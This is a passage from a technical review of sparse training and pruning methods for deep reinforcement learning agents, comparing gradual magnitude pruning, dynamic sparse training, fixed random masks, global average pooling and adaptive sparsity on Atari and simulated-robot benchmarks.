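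Even the standard Humanoid task had useless inputs. Grooten and colleagues note that in versions 1 to 3, a bug keeps the contact-force inputs at zero. Removing connections from these inputs doesn't change the network's output, which may have made the network look easier to thin in some experiments. The bug can't be the whole explanation, because RNM-TD3 used version 5, where it had been fixed, and SET still matched the dense agent at 87.5% sparsity.

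In another experiment, Grooten and colleagues shuffled all the inputs every million steps. Returns dropped sharply at each shuffle, and ANF recovered faster than the dense agents by moving its connections to the new positions of the useful inputs. Sparse training helped the agent adapt to change here, although only the order of the inputs changed and the robot's task stayed the same.

### The same sparsity with different connections

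If the useful connections differ between tasks, the best mask should differ too. Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025), in *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by holding sparsity at 91% and changing only which connections remained. They trained DQN with one hidden layer on two games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per setting. The masks never changed during training. One type connected each neuron to random pixels, another to neighbouring pixels, and a third to pixels that help predict one another.

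In Breakout, the predictive mask had an average return of about 10, close to the dense network's return of about 11, and the random mask did worse. In Space Invaders, the random mask reached about 40, well ahead of the predictive mask, and the dense network reached 50. The mask based on neighbouring pixels did worst in both games, even though convolutional networks use the same idea with great success. It may have failed because this network, unlike a convolutional one, didn't share weights between positions in the image.

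The ranking also changed when Davelouis and colleagues froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights and trained only the output layer. In Space Invaders, the neighbouring-pixel mask went from worst to best and beat the dense network. A mask that suits fixed random features may therefore be a bad choice for a network that learns its features.

Only one type of mask matched the dense network in both games when all layers learned. To make it, Davelouis and colleagues trained a dense network with a penalty on the size of its weights, then kept the connections with the largest weights. So a fixed mask with 9% of the connections can be enough for these small games, but finding it took a full dense training run.

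## Pruning that lets larger value networks improve

Value networks in reinforcement learning often get worse as they grow, whereas in most of deep learning a larger network does better if there is enough data to train it. Graesser and colleagues found that GMP at 90% sparsity raised the score of a DQN with a ResNet by about 50%. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then tested whether pruning would also let such a network benefit from extra width.

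They trained DQN and Rainbow on 15 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five runs per game. The network was the Impala ResNet, a 15-layer convolutional network with shortcuts around some of its layers. They multiplied the number of channels in the convolutional layers by up to five and compared dense training with GMP at 95% sparsity. They scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score, then averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of a few extreme games.

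The dense networks did worse with every increase in width, while the pruned ones did better. Pruned wide networks scored almost 60% higher than the original dense network with DQN, and almost 50% higher with Rainbow. The original network had the standard width, so the harm that extra width does to dense networks doesn't inflate these gains. At triple width, pruned networks also did better than dense ones across all 60 Atari games, and pruning improved two newer value-based agents, IQN and Munchausen-IQN.

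### How many weights remain

A convolutional layer's weights connect its input channels to its output channels, so tripling both multiplies the number of weights by nine. At 95% sparsity, the widened layer keeps $9 \times 0.05 = 0.45$ times as many weights as the original layer had. But most of the network's weights are in the dense layer that follows the convolutional layers. Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept that layer at 512 neurons, so only its inputs tripled, and its number of weights tripled as a result.

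Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, published exact weight counts for a version of this network that reads 64 × 64 images and has 256 neurons in the dense layer. The same arithmetic gives the counts at triple width:

| Part of the network | Standard width | Triple width | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer after the convolutions | 524,544 | 1,573,120 | 3.0 times |
| Everything else | 101,712 | 877,520 | 8.6 times |
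| Total | 626,256 | 2,450,640 | 3.9 times |

Five percent of the larger total is about 122,500 weights, or a fifth of the original network. The fraction is probably slightly lower for the Atari network, which takes larger images as input and has a larger dense layer. So the pruned network performs better than the original with far fewer weights, although it has all the weights of the wide network for the first fifth of training.

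### Where the gain appears

With DQN at triple width, 90% and 95% sparsity both improved the score by 33%, and 99% sparsity left it unchanged. At 99%, the network ends with roughly 4% as many weights as the original dense network.

The gain from pruning depends on the network. With the older, smaller convolutional network, pruning helped Rainbow but did little for DQN. Widening the dense version of that network made Rainbow slightly worse and DQN better, so in these experiments pruning helped where extra width hurt performance.

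Pruned networks still scored higher than wide dense ones when Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed the training settings. Dividing the learning rate by the width factor improved the dense networks, but not enough to match the pruned ones. The pruned networks also scored higher with batches of 16 and 64 examples instead of 32, with other values of a stabilising constant in Adam, and with three-step targets for DQN.

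At higher replay ratios, pruned Rainbow agents still scored higher than dense ones, but the pruned agents' scores fell faster as the ratio rose. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that the pruning schedule may need adjusting at these ratios. The schedule is measured in frames, so a higher replay ratio means more updates between any two points on it.

Pruning gave no gain on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames. It did help two agents designed for this benchmark when they were trained for 40 million frames. One of them, DrQ(ε), got worse during the longer training with a dense network but not with a pruned one. This fits the idea that pruning prevents damage that builds up over time, although gradual magnitude pruning also has little time to work in only 100,000 steps.

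Pruning also helped in offline training, where agents learned from a fixed 5% sample of the experience that a DQN had collected in 17 games. It improved two versions of conservative Q-learning, a method that holds down value estimates for actions missing from the data. The gains were largest in wide networks, but at standard width pruning also prevented performance from collapsing late in training. Because the data was fixed, at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on changing data, although the targets the network learns from still change.

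One experiment tested whether the final sparse network could keep learning by training DQN for 100 million frames but finishing pruning by frame 32 million. The network then trained for 68 million frames with a fixed mask and 5% of its weights, and it maintained its performance. It also reached high scores sooner than a network pruned on a schedule stretched to the full run.

The results were weaker for actor-critic agents on simulated robots. With SAC networks five times the usual width, pruning helped on Walker2d and Ant but made no clear difference on the other three tasks. PPO's results didn't really change, apart from a possible small gain on Humanoid. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that the Atari agents have convolutional layers and the robot agents don't, which may explain the weaker results.

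### Comparing pruning with other remedies

Pruning might work because it keeps weights small or because it restores plasticity, but there are simpler methods for both. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared GMP with weight decay, Reset, ReDo and a normalisation method that holds a norm at 1. GMP beat all four at every width and throughout training. Most of the others got worse as the network grew.

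They tuned these alternatives to some extent, trying five strengths of weight decay, four dormancy thresholds for ReDo, and several choices of reset interval and of which layers to reset. Even with the best interval, Reset scored far below the ordinary dense network. But this comparison used a replay ratio of 0.25, while Nikishin and colleagues designed Reset for agents that make many more updates. It also left out layer normalisation. The comparison therefore shows that pruning works better than these four methods under standard Atari settings, but not that it beats the best available remedy.

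RigL helped somewhat but didn't match GMP. A 2024 workshop paper, *A Closer Look at Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same ranking for DQN on several Atari games. It also tested removing biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. This improved RigL, left fewer dormant neurons and made training more stable at high sparsity, but it had the opposite effect on GMP. RigL may have improved because a neuron with few connections depends heavily on its bias, so a negative bias can easily keep it switched off. This wouldn't explain the GMP result. Still, the bias results suggest that part of the gap between the two methods comes from details of the network that have little to do with how they choose connections.

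The rewound network from the lottery ticket experiment, which had GMP's final mask, did worse than the dense network. But it was still improving at 40 million frames, when the dense network had begun to decline, so it might have overtaken the dense network in a longer run. The fixed mask seems to have slowed learning without causing the decline seen in the dense network.

### Measurements inside the networks

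Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tracked several indicators in four games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro and Video Pinball. The pruned networks had less variable value estimates, smaller weights, fewer dormant neurons and a higher effective rank than the dense ones. In Breakout and Video Pinball, they also compared the gradients from different training examples, which were strongly correlated in dense networks, some positively and some negatively, and much less correlated in pruned ones.

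All of these differences are usually associated with better plasticity, but some may be weak evidence of it. Masking alone lowers the weight norm. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, the smallest 95% account for about 72% of the sum of squares, so removing them cuts the norm almost in half before any further training.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because an agent that plays better sees different situations and learns from different targets. Fewer dormant neurons could be a result of better play as well as a cause of it. A direct test would compare how well copies of both networks learn the same new task. The steady performance over 68 million frames is probably the best evidence here that pruned networks keep learning, but it isn't a direct test either.

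### The layer after the image features

A different explanation puts the fault in one layer of the dense network. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of features with height $H$, width $W$ and $C$ channels. Standard agents flatten this grid into a single list of $H \times W \times C$ numbers and connect every number to every neuron in the next layer. If that layer has $D$ neurons, it needs

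$$H \times W \times C \times D$$

weights. Flattening also hides which numbers came from neighbouring positions or from the same channel, so the dense layer has to learn those relationships again.

The first evidence came from mixtures of experts, which had also helped large value networks. In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of one of these, SoftMoE, improve performance. SoftMoE divides the grid into tokens, one for each position, and applies the same weights to every token. A single large expert did as well as several, so the benefit didn't come from having many experts. Tokenising also improved a simplified Rainbow that had no experts. Shuffling the grid before dividing it gave the worst performance of all the arrangements they tried, even though the number of weights was the same,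 so keeping the spatial structure must matter too.

Sokar and Castro (2025) extended the argument to pruning in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Rainbow with the Impala network on 20 Atari games. When they made every layer four times as wide, many neurons in the dense layer went dormant, but few did in the convolutional layers. Widening only the dense layer, to reach the same total number of weights, reduced performance by almost the same amount as widening every layer.

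The next experiment applied GMP, RigL and static sparse training at 90% sparsity, either to the whole network or only to its fully connected layers. All three methods worked better when the convolutional layers stayed dense. If pruning helped simply by reducing the number of weights across the network, restricting it to one part should have reduced the benefit.

Their own remedy is global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid of values with its average:

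$$g_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_{ijc}$$

Here $F_{ijc}$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $(i, j)$. The next layer now needs only $C \times D$ weights. Pooling scored higher than GMP, RigL, static sparse training, tokenising with one expert, weight decay and layer normalisation. It also helped large networks on Atari 100k, where GMP had not. Pooling took the least computing time, while the sparse methods, which used masks, ran slowly.

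Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues got the idea of pooling from a programming mistake. While they were experimenting with GMP, the mistake shrank only the layer after flattening, to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well. They then added pooling to the Impala network and trained PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. At double width, pooling cut the network from 1,441,680 weights to 409,488 and improved its scores on unseen levels. GMP gave no improvement in the same test. Trumpp and colleagues suspect this is because GMP's earlier successes were with value-based agents and because their own runs were short, at 25 million steps.

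Besides shrinking a layer, pooling averages over positions, which makes the agent less sensitive to where an object appears on the screen. The results suggest that this helps, since the gains from pooling were largest in games where the view doesn't follow the player. GMP doesn't have this effect because each connection it keeps still takes input from one fixed position. This may be why pooling outperforms pruning even if both relieve the same bottleneck.

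Larger images provide another test, because the flattened layer grows with the square of the image's width. Going from 64 × 64 to 112 × 112 pixels roughly triples its number of weights, while a pooled network stays the same size. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at five resolutions on Procgen. The pooled network scored 28% higher when each design used its best resolution and width. The flattened network also accumulated inactive neurons. But on the harder version of the games, higher resolution reliably helped both designs, so a very large flattened layer doesn't always prevent a network from improving.

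### What remains of the case for pruning

Pooling is a better first choice than pruning for an agent that learns from images, because it is simpler and faster and scored higher in the direct comparison. Much of the gain from pruning in Rainbow probably came from removing weights from the layer after flattening.

This explanation fits the results for DQN less well. Tokenising with a single expert gave DQN no significant improvement, whereas pruning improved it by almost 60%. The tokenising study, by Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, widened the dense layer, while the pruning study, by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, widened the convolutional layers. Even so, if flattening were the whole problem, tokenising should have helped DQN too. Sokar and Castro also compared pooling with pruning but didn't combine them, so pruning might still improve a network that already uses pooling.

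Results from agents that don't use images give a stronger reason to look for explanations beyond flattening. A simulated robot's observations are already a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, so there is no grid to flatten, yet pruning still helped SAC on two of five tasks. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested larger networks on two hard tasks of this kind, making a simulated dog and humanoid run. Their agent has an actor, a critic and an encoder that learns to predict what happens next. They trained each part separately, with different designs and kinds of sparsity, and removed 60% of the connections.

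In the encoder, design mattered much more than sparsity. With layer normalisation and shortcuts around layers, a dense encoder kept improving as it grew. Critics of the usual size did about equally well with or without sparsity. But when Ma and colleagues made the critic three or five times as wide and deep, dense training failed badly with most designs, and even the best design didn't fully solve the problem. Methods that changed the connections during training, including one that gradually made a dense network sparse, made large critics much more reliable.

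So sparsity can help a large critic even without a flattened layer, but this experiment doesn't specifically support GMP. Its gradual method was a version of RigL with rising sparsity, and the most consistent results came from keeping sparsity constant while moving the connections. Ma and colleagues had earlier got large networks to improve just by removing random connections before training.

### Letting the agent set its own sparsity

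GMP needs a final sparsity chosen in advance, and 95% suits a wide network better than a small one. *Eau De Q-Network* (Vincent, Faust and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses the sparsity during training. It takes advantage of the delayed copy of the network that DQN uses to compute its targets and replaces at regular intervals.

1. Train five networks with different sparsities on the same targets, and add up each one's error.
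2. When it is time to replace the delayed copy, use the network with the lowest total error.
3. Keep that network, with its sparsity unchanged, as one of the next five.
4. Fill each of the other four places by drawing three of the old networks at random and copying the one with the lowest error.
5. Prune those copies further by random amounts, and repeat.

Because the best network always survives without further pruning, the method can stop raising sparsity when sparser networks fit the targets less well. For a copy with sparsity $s_t$, the new sparsity is

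$$s_{t'} = s_t + \min\left\{\frac{1-s_t}{t_{\text{final}}-t}\,(t'-t)\,U,\ \ 0.01\,(1-s_t)\right\}$$

where $t'$ is the time of the next replacement, $t_{\text{final}}$ is the end of training and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 3. With $U = 1$, sparsity would rise in a straight line to 100%. The second term limits each step to 1% of the remaining weights. If a network is at 50% sparsity with 200 replacements to go, $U = 1$ adds 0.25 percentage points and no step can add more than 0.5.

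GST also adjusts to progress, raising sparsity only when the agent beats its best reward. Eau De Q-Network relies on training error instead, so it also works offline, where the agent collects no new rewards. However, a low error only means that a network fits its current targets, which may be wrong. The method in *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) learns what to remove while SAC trains. On two robot tasks, its networks were less than half the size of those in the baseline method, OFE.

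Vincent and colleagues tested their method with DQN on ten Atari games. They gave the dense layer 32, 512 or 2,048 neurons, which made networks of about 0.3, 4 and 16 million weights. The adaptive method performed about as well as dense training at all three sizes. GMP with a fixed sparsity target of 95% performed poorly with the smallest network, where it left only about 16,000 weights. The adaptive method pruned that network less than the larger ones in every game except Pong, and its final sparsity never fell below 79%.

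The results for SAC were similar, although the method pruned only the critics. With the usual 256 neurons per hidden layer, its final sparsity was as low as 50% on Humanoid, and fixed pruning to 95% clearly hurt performance. When Vincent and colleagues gave GMP the final sparsities that the adaptive method had found, GMP did just as well. The final sparsity therefore seems to matter more than the exact schedule used to reach it, and the main benefit of the adaptive method is that it finds a safe level in a single run.

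In offline training with the small network, the adaptive method scored higher than GMP, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped and both scored below dense training. With the large network, all three methods reached similar scores, which then slowly declined. These results are less favourable to pruning than the offline gains that Obando-Ceron and colleagues reported.

None of these experiments reproduced the large improvement over dense training. The weight counts match those of the older convolutional network rather than the Impala ResNet, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues had also found little gain for DQN with that network. Vincent and colleagues aimed to make small agents play as well as dense ones, which is easier than making large agents play better.

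The adaptive method still requires choosing an upper limit on $U$. Raising it gives sparser networks with lower returns, but a poor choice hurts performance less than setting GMP's final sparsity too high. Training five networks together took 1.39 times as long as GMP with DQN and 1.08 times as long with SAC, which is less time than running GMP twice to compare two sparsities.

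## Whether connections need to change during training

GMP removes connections gradually, SET repeatedly replaces them, and static sparse training uses a fixed random mask. If static sparse training worked as well as the other two, having few connections would be enough without changing them during training.

Early results suggested that connections do need to change during training. In the benchmark by Graesser and colleagues, static sparse training was clearly worse than SET, RigL and GMP, and on Atari a network retrained with GMP's final mask did worse than a dense one. But Ma and colleagues later found that in much larger networks, a fixed random mask can beat dense training by a wide margin.

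### One random mask, chosen before training

Ma and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG, a simpler predecessor of TD3, to control a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid. Both tasks are hard; the dog's actor, for example, takes 223 inputs and produces 38 outputs at every step. The networks used SimBa, a reinforcement learning architecture that standardises the agent's observations and passes them through blocks with layer normalisation and a shortcut around each block. The actor and critic each had a random mask that followed the Erdős–Rényi rule and stayed fixed throughout training.

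SimBa had already made larger networks usable, but dense networks did best at twice the default width, or about 17 million weights, and got worse beyond that. Making the default network deeper also hurt performance. Ma and colleagues then kept the number of trainable weights at 17 million and made the network wider or deeper, raising the sparsity to compensate. These larger sparse networks beat the best dense one. Golubeva and colleagues had seen a similar effect on ImageNet when they spread a fixed number of weights over more neurons.

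In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the size fixed and varied the sparsity from 10% to 90%. They did this for the default network and for one about 24 times as large:

| Sparsity | Weights left, default network | Weights left, large network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 million | 109 million |
| 50% | 2.25 million | 54.5 million |
| 90% | 0.45 million | 10.9 million |

The large networks improved as sparsity rose, with returns up to 40% higher than the large dense network's on tasks such as Humanoid Walk and Dog Run. The default networks improved slightly at low sparsity but performed much worse at high sparsity.

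At 90% sparsity, the large network still has more than twice as many weights as the dense default network. So these results show only that about 11 million weights are enough for these tasks, not that large networks tolerate any amount of sparsity. The 40% figure also overstates the benefit of sparsity, because the dense network in that comparison was already larger than the size at which dense networks perform best. The comparison at 17 million weights is fairer, and the sparse networks also performed better there.

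### Testing for lost plasticity with Reset

In the large dense critics, the share of dormant neurons rose and the gradients collapsed late in training. Neither happened in the sparse critics. Their effective rank approached its maximum of 256, while the large dense critics had a lower rank than the small ones. Actors deteriorated little, even in large dense agents.

These indicators only correlate with plasticity, so Ma and colleagues also tested an intervention, Reset, which reinitialises layers so that they can learn again. Reset should therefore help a network that has lost plasticity. It greatly improved the large dense agents, but it did not help the large sparse agents and sometimes made them slightly worse.

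The dense agents therefore had a problem that fresh weights could fix, while any such problem in the sparse agents was too mild to justify the disruption. This is stronger evidence than a count of dormant neurons. But Reset also erases overfitting to early experience, so the test doesn't show whether the mask prevented that overfitting or a loss of the ability to learn.

### Images, short runs and streams of experience

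Ma and colleagues got similar results in three other settings. For control from images, they widened only the critic of an agent called DrQ-v2. Dense critics improved gradually with width, and critics at 80% sparsity improved much more. On a four-legged running task, many neurons in a dense critic four times as wide became inactive during training, and the mask largely prevented this.

The Atari 100k experiments used a version of Rainbow tuned for short training runs, with an Impala network three times the usual width. Networks with a fixed mask at 40% or 80% sparsity usually beat dense ones of the same width, although the best level varied between games. GMP had given no gain on this benchmark, perhaps because it prunes too late in such a short run, whereas a fixed mask is in place from the first step.

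The third setting was streaming, in which an agent learns from each experience as it arrives and then discards it. On Ant and Walker2d, fixed masks made wider networks useful and let the agent learn from less experience. SparseInit had a similar benefit, even though it lets its zero weights change during training. So at least some of the benefit here seems to come from starting sparse, whether or not the network stays sparse.

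A fixed mask was enough to beat dense training, but none of these experiments included a method that moves connections, so a changing mask might have done even better.

### Actor, critic and encoder need different treatment

In their later study of separate modules, Ma and colleagues made that comparison. They tested five training regimes on the encoder, critic and actor of their agent, which is called MR.Q:

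1. Dense training.
2. A fixed random mask at 60% sparsity.
3. RigL at a constant 60% sparsity.
4. RigL with sparsity rising from 0% to 60%.
5. RigL with sparsity falling from 60% to 0%.

Regimes 2 and 3 have the same number of connections throughout, so comparing them isolates the effect of moving connections. Regime 4 is like GMP, but it also regrows connections while it prunes.

Ma and colleagues applied these regimes to one part of the agent at a time and trained the other two densely. They also varied the design of the part under study, with or without layer normalisation and shortcuts, and with ReLU or ELU neurons. An ELU behaves like a ReLU for positive inputs but also passes a gradient for negative ones, so it is less likely to stop learning.

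Network design mattered more than the training regime. Encoders without layer normalisation failed under all five regimes because their effective rank collapsed, and adding layer normalisation prevented the collapse. In actors and critics of the usual size, the regimes differed little, especially when the network was well designed. ELU, a remedy for dead neurons, improved encoders but made actors clearly worse.

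The regimes mattered more once Ma and colleagues made each part three or five times as wide and deep:

| Part | What it learns from | Weights at the three sizes | Best regime for large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Rewards and next situations | 2, 37 and 154 million | Dense, if the design is good |
| Critic | Targets that include its own estimates | 3, 33 and 139 million | RigL at constant sparsity |
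| Actor | The critic's estimates of its actions | 1.3, 16 and 69 million | Fixed random mask |

The encoder's training is the closest to supervised learning, because its targets depend more on the environment than on changing value estimates. A well-designed encoder therefore had few problems for sparsity to fix.

The critic has to follow targets that move as it learns, and large dense critics developed many dormant neurons. Moving the connections during training reduced dormancy. Sparsity also raised the effective rank, but only in critics with shortcuts. Without shortcuts, the rank could collapse even when few neurons were dormant. The best large critics therefore needed a good design and few connections, and those connections had to move during training. Raising the sparsity gradually gave no extra advantage.

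Actors had fewer dormant neurons to begin with, and shortcuts removed most of those. Moving an actor's connections therefore brings little benefit, and it has a drawback, because any change to the actor can alter the agent's behaviour, which alters the data it collects and the actions that the critic uses to compute its targets. Large actors' returns varied much more when connections moved than when the mask was fixed. Ma and colleagues conclude that actors need stable paths for their gradients. That explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them, and a gentler schedule of mask updates might work better for actors.

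They then combined the best regime for each part in an agent with 362 million weights. At that size, ordinary MR.Q failed completely. Shortcuts prevented the failure, and the combined regimes improved performance substantially further. In this agent's critic, RigL beat SET, although the two had been about equal in small agents. SET's random growth may be too slow in a network this large, as it seemed to be in ResNet-50.

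The same split between actor and critic also worked for SAC and DDPG with SimBa. In a SAC agent with 207 million weights, moving connections during training helped the critic but hurt the actor. So the fixed masks in the first study were probably a good choice for its actors but not the best for its critics.

The main weakness of the module study is that it compares the regimes on only two tasks and at a single sparsity.

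### Repairing a mask once

A fixed mask may perform poorly because it was badly chosen, in which case a small correction at the start could be enough. In *Topology-Aware Revival for Efficient Sparse Training*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed restoring a few randomly chosen connections to each layer after pruning and then freezing the mask. They argue that these connections act as a reserve that the network can use when its behaviour and data have changed.

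Take a layer that links $n_{\text{in}}$ neurons to $n_{\text{out}}$ others, so that $N = n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}$. If pruning kept $K$ connections and removed $D$, the method restores

$$R = \min\left(D,\ \max\left(\frac{N \ln N}{2} - K,\ rD\right)\right)$$

where $r$ is usually 1%. The term $N \ln N / 2$ is a floor on the number of connections, borrowed from the theory of random graphs. Around this number, a random graph stops having isolated points.

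For a 256 × 256 layer, $N$ is 512 and the floor is

$$\frac{512 \times \ln 512}{2} \approx 1{,}597$$

connections, or 2.4% of the 65,536 possible ones. Each neuron then has about six connections on average, and if they are placed at random, about one neuron in the whole layer has none.

Jin and colleagues mostly used 70% or 80% sparsity, far from this floor. At 70%, the layer keeps about 19,700 connections if all layers are equally sparse. The floor has no effect there, and the method restores 1% of the missing connections, about 460.

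The floor matters more in narrow layers. A critic's output layer links 256 neurons to one, so $N$ is 257 and the floor is 713 connections. Only 256 are possible, so the method restores all of them. Much of the rule's practical effect in an evenly pruned agent is therefore to make the critic's output layer dense. Sokar, Mocanu and colleagues had kept that layer dense from the start when they combined SET with TD3.

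To test whether the placement of the restored connections matters, Jin and colleagues also tried uniform revival, which restores 1% of the missing connections in every layer and ignores the floor. For Humanoid with TD3, they added a control with a fixed mask at 69% sparsity, which has about as many connections as the 70% networks after revival. These are average returns over five runs, and the dense network reached 6,597:

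| How the mask was chosen | Fixed, 70% | Fixed, 69% | Uniform revival | Topology-aware revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | 6,400 | 6,439 | 6,927 | 6,937 |
| SynFlow | 343 | 355 | 6,178 | 6,334 |
| ERK | 6,395 | 6,284 | 6,387 | 6,812 |

SynFlow is a pruning method designed to preserve the flow of signals through the network without using any data. Here its mask made learning almost impossible, probably because it left some layer with too few connections. Adding a few connections across every layer fixed this, but starting with the same total number of connections did not. The parameter counts in this control are close enough to rule out the small increase in size as the cause of the improvement.

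Jin and colleagues ran the matched control only on Humanoid with TD3. In their other comparisons, a revived network has at least 2% more connections than the fixed one at 70% sparsity, and at least 4% more at 80%. They describe uniform revival as having the same budget as their method, but by their formulas uniform revival restores fewer connections wherever the floor applies.

The evidence for the floor itself is weak. With the largest-weights mask and with SynFlow, uniform revival achieved nearly all of the gain in the table. In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the standard ERK rule leaves every layer either fully dense or well above the floor at these sparsities. Both kinds of revival then restore the same number of random connections in each layer, so any difference between them should be chance. On HalfCheetah with ERK masks, the topology-aware version scored about 700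 points more than uniform revival with TD3 (8,082 against 7,379) and about 700 points less with SAC (8,447 against 9,149), with each figure averaged over only three runs. Several of the reported gains over fixed masks are no larger than these differences.

Topology-aware revival also beat SET and RigL in most comparisons, but those baselines look weak. On HalfCheetah with TD3, SET reached only 59% of the dense agent's return at 70% sparsity, and its three runs varied widely. In *RNM-TD3*, SET reached 95% at 75% sparsity, also on HalfCheetah. When Jin and colleagues made the networks four times as wide, their method ranged from 3.5% worse than SET to 14.9% better than RigL.

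Restoring a small number of connections can fix a bad mask with almost no overhead. It is less clear whether these connections also provide spare capacity for adapting to later changes in the data, since a layer with too few connections would need them even if the data never changed.

### Starting sparse and growing

Neuroplastic Expansion reverses the direction of GMP. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that an agent needs little capacity for the poor data it collects at first and more as its behaviour improves. Their method has four steps:

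1. Start with about 25% of the connections, placed by the Erdős–Rényi rule, and keep the first and last layers dense.
2. Every 20,000 to 25,000 steps, add the absent connections with the largest gradients.
3. Remove connections of neurons that have stopped producing any output, up to a limit of 20% to 40% of the number just added. These connections can return later.
4. Late in training, when the share of active neurons has stopped changing much, train more often on the oldest quarter of the replay buffer.

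Neuroplastic Expansion was tested with TD3 on five simulated robots for 6 million steps, twice the usual length, with seven runs each. It beat Reset, ReDo, layer normalisation and plasticity injection, which adds new output layers during training, on four of the five. In another test, an agent trained on four robots in turn and went through the sequence three times. Neuroplastic Expansion did much better than ordinary TD3 and about as well as Reset on most of the robots, and it beat Reset on Humanoid.

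On HalfCheetah, growing a network by adding random connections beat a dense network of the same final size, and choosing the connections by gradient worked better still. Removing dead neurons also helped, raising the average return from 368 to 491 on a walking task with image inputs and from 382 to 425 on a pole-balancing task. As in the module study, the critic benefited most. Limiting the method to the critic reduced performance only a little, while limiting it to the actor reduced it a lot.

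Changing the connections also caused instability. Without step 4, the final return on Ant fell from 7,749 to 7,235, and the variation between runs was almost four times as large. In several HalfCheetah runs, the robot lost the ability to stand up after a fall, which shows that changing a network to keep it plastic can erase skills that are still needed.

These results don't establish that adding connections is what helps. Liu and colleagues compared their method with dense networks, and a network that stayed at 75% sparsity might have done as well. On Ant, the starting sparsity did matter, with returns of about 7,700 at 70% to 80%, 7,255 at 65% and 6,963 at 85%. In the module study, falling sparsity was less reliable than constant sparsity for large critics, although the version with falling sparsity didn't target dead neurons or revisit old experience.

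### Moving connections in networks of the usual size

*RNM-TD3* has one of the cleaner comparisons of fixed and changing masks in ordinary agents. Both versions use N:M patterns, and the results below are for the better of the patterns tried at 50% sparsity. The returns are fractions of the dense agent's:

| Task | Fixed mask | Updated mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 1.01 |
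| Humanoid | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Updating the mask helped on all four tasks, but agents with fixed masks already came close to the dense agent or outperformed it. At higher sparsity, updating still helped in every setting except Humanoid at 87.5%, where the agent with updated masks collapsed. When its actor got stuck, the weights hardly changed relative to one another, so the mask stopped changing too. Drawing a completely new random mask whenever this happened eliminated the early failures.

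The number of connections that change can be small. On HalfCheetah at 75% sparsity, updating every 4,000 steps gave the best return, and successive actor masks differed in 346 positions on average. Each swap changes two positions, so about 173 of roughly 17,500 connections, or 1%, moved at each update.

When the mask was updated every 10 steps, successive masks differed in only 6 positions, and returns were lowest. *RNM-TD3* attributes this to too little flexibility. But a run of a million steps has 100,000 such updates, or about 300,000 swaps, compared with about 43,000 for the 4,000-step interval, so the frequently updated mask changed more in total. More likely, its connections had too little time to learn, or the same ones kept switching on and off.

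### Why the studies disagree about fixed masks

The studies differ in size, sparsity and what they compare a fixed mask with:

| Study | Largest networks | Sparsity | Result for fixed masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graesser and colleagues | 256 neurons per hidden layer in SAC | 50–99% | Clearly worse than SET and RigL |
| Tan and colleagues | Usual size for TD3 and SAC | 75–98% | Worse than SET and RigL on average |
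| *RNM-TD3* | 256 neurons per hidden layer | 50–87.5% | Usually somewhat worse than updated masks |
| Jin and colleagues | 1,024 neurons per hidden layer | 70–95% | Often as good as SET and RigL, better after repair |
| Ma and colleagues, whole agents | 109 million weights | 10–90% | Better than dense |
| Ma and colleagues, separate modules | 139 million weights in the critic | 60% | Best for actors, worse than RigL for critics |

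The results conflict partly because the dense baselines differ. Dense training works well in small agents, so a fixed mask has to match a network that already learns well. In the 109-million-weight agents, dense training had broken down, so a fixed mask could do much better than dense training without being the best sparse method.

The number of connections per neuron also matters. A neuron with 256 possible inputs keeps about 13 of them at 95% sparsity. With 2,560 possible inputs, the width of the largest critics in the 109-million-weight agents, it keeps about 256 at 90% sparsity. A random mask can easily cut off something important when only 13 connections remain, but 256 connections leave many other routes for the same information. The choice of connections therefore matters more in small networks, and moving them during training can correct a bad choice.

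Shortcuts probably also make fixed masks safer, since they carry signals past a badly connected layer. SimBa has shortcuts, unlike the usual networks for TD3 and SAC. The benefit of shortcuts doesn't depend on sparsity, though. In the module study, the largest actors without them collapsed under every regime, including a fixed mask.

Moving connections helps only if the training signal is good enough to identify which ones to keep. On Walker2d with TD3, at 95% to 97% sparsity, Tan and colleagues measured 42.9% of the dense agent's return with a fixed mask, 39.3% with SET and 35.7% with RigL. RigL reached 98.1% once they added better targets and a better replay buffer.

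## Learning many tasks at once

Most of the agents described so far learned one task. In multi-task reinforcement learning, one agent practises several tasks in one training run and shares some of its weights between them. Sharing helps when tasks have something in common, such as recognising a door, but interferes with learning when they need different values of the same weight. If one task's gradient would raise a weight by 3 and another's would lower it by 2, the combined step raises it by 1, which slows progress on the first task and worsens performance on the second. Tasks with larger rewards can also dominate training, and the critic has to estimate values for every task.

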